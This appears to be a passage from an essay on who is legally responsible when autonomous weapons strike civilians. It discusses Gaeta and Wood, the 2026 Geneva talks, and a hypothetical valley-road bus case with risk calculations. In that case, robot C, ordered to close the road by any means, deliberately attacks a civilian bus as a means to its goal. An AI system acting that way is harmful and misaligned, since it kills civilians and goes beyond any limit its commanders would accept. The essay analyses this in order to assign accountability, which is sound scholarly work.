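Gaeta is mainly concerned with whose act an attack is. She argues that the user of a weapon always carries out the attack, even in what the US military calls an unintended engagement, when the system fails and strikes something its operator never meant to hit. She rejects the possible argument that when a weapon selects a target by itself, the attack is the weapon's act and the user has done nothing that a court could punish. She also holds that the attack is an act of the state whose forces used the weapon. Otherwise, it would be almost impossible to establish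 that a state had broken the rules on how to fight. It is harder to hold programmers responsible for war crimes, because a war crime must be connected with an armed conflict, and programmers usually finish their work in peacetime, before anyone knows where an army will use the weapon.

Gaeta's position does not depend on denying that robots have intentions. When the soldier attacks, the act is hers, and the officer is liable for ordering it. When B attacks, the law can treat the officer as the attacker and ignore any intention B has. But showing that the act was his does not show that he had the guilty mind, which depends on what he decided before he sent B out.

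### Extending a will or handing it over

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, the philosopher Wood (2026) argues that an officer who cannot call a weapon back can still control it by setting limits beforehand, such as where it may go and what it may attack. He illustrates this with a thermostat that learns to keep an office at what *feels* like 72°F to its owner. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a colleague with a medical condition who arrives for a meeting may fall ill. Wood holds that the owner controlled the thermostat all along. The owner had set it up and knew what it did, but forgot about his colleague.

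Wood distinguishes will-extending systems, which extend their user's will, from will-offloading systems, which replace it. The difference depends partly on how people use a machine. An officer who tells C to fire at military trucks on one road between dusk and midnight has decided what it should attack, and C works out the details. If he instead tells C to isolate the garrison by whatever means work best, he has left it to choose what, and perhaps whom, to destroy.

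Wood assumes that current and near-future autonomous systems are not agents and don't literally decide anything. The distinction is useful even without that assumption, because the soldier, who is an agent, can also either carry out her officer's decision or make one that he has left to her. Some cases fall in between. An order to stop the trucks leaves B to pick the first target, but few people would say that the officer has handed over the decision to kill.

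### The Geneva talks

States have discussed such weapons for years in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A group of government experts spent three years on possible rules and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to delegates. An earlier version of the group's text, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), stated that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". That wording was still in the draft in March 2026, when Stop Killer Robots welcomed it in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) and added that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control over the weapons.

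The parties met in November to decide what to do next. Nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons that can kill without a human giving the final order, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). But on 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports.

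Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the conference cut back its text during the last night. A "protocol" became an "instrument", and at about half past three in the morning, after a long dispute over the verb, "negotiate" became "elaborate" and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared. Russia had reportedly objected to all the words that were replaced or removed. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty and regards the result as a failure, while the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward. Both agree that no new binding rules exist. For now, courts would have to judge an attack by a robot under laws that states wrote for people.

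### The bus on the valley road

Suppose a bus full of villagers comes round the bend at dusk. B's detector classifies it as a supply truck. B fires, and several passengers die. The officer who sent B is asleep at his headquarters, and the trucks he wanted to stop are not on the road.

B fired at this vehicle to achieve its goal of stopping trucks. If intention is a matter of functional role, B intended to attack the vehicle as a truck, but did not intend to attack a bus or kill civilians. Engineers could confirm this by replaying the evening with the correct label and seeing whether B held its fire. Anyone who thinks intention requires consciousness will say that B intended nothing. Both sides would still agree that the fault lay in the detector, not the goal.

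The officer intended B to fire at trucks and had never heard of this bus. On Gaeta's view, he still carried out the attack on it, but he may not have committed a crime. If the soldier had fired at the bus in fog by honest mistake, she would not have intentionally attacked civilians. The officer can claim the same excuse, though its strength depends on what he knew.

Suppose tests had shown that B's detector mistakes one bus in ten for a truck at dusk, and the officer had read the results. If *n* buses pass and the mistakes are independent, the probability that B fires at at least one of them is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

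| What the officer knew about traffic at dusk | Probability that B fires at a bus |
|---|---|
| One bus will pass during the mission | 10% |
| Twenty buses will pass during the mission | 88% |
| Twenty will pass on each of three evenings | 99.8% |

In the last case, the officer knew that B was practically certain to attack a bus. Appeal judges at the International Criminal Court held in 2014 that being aware that something will occur in the ordinary course of events means being virtually certain of it, so a prosecutor could argue that he had the required intent. If the risk were 88%, that argument would probably fail at the ICC. A prosecutor might succeed before a court that accepts recklessness, as the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did in 2003 when it convicted a general over attacks on civilians in Sarajevo. With one bus and a 10% risk, the officer might not be a war criminal, but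 he could still have broken the rule that anyone who plans an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is not civilian. He could have kept B out of the valley until the last bus had gone, or required a person to confirm each target.

The engineers met their responsibility if they measured the error and reported it. If they hid it, they deserve much of the blame, though a court might have to charge them with something other than a war crime. The state is responsible for the attack as its own act, and must make reparation if the attack broke its obligations, for instance because the officer neglected those precautions. The army should take B out of service and repair its detector. Doing so would not punish B, although surveys suggest that many people would want to blame the robot as well.

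The case is harder if the officer sends C and orders it to close the road by any means. C correctly recognises the bus, works out that a burning wreck at the bend will stop the trucks, and fires. The deaths no longer result from a mistake. C's plan uses an attack on civilians as a means, much as the Terror Bomber's does, and C would presumably reject an option that let the bus escape. If this kind of planning is enough for intention, C intended to attack the bus and was the only party that did.

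The valley case is a version of Sparrow's. A court can't try C, and it can't convict the officer of intentionally attacking civilians if he neither meant this to happen nor knew that it would. But he is answerable for giving an armed machine an order with no limits and leaving it to decide whom to kill. Depending on what he knew about C, the charge might be recklessness, negligence or a breach of military duty.
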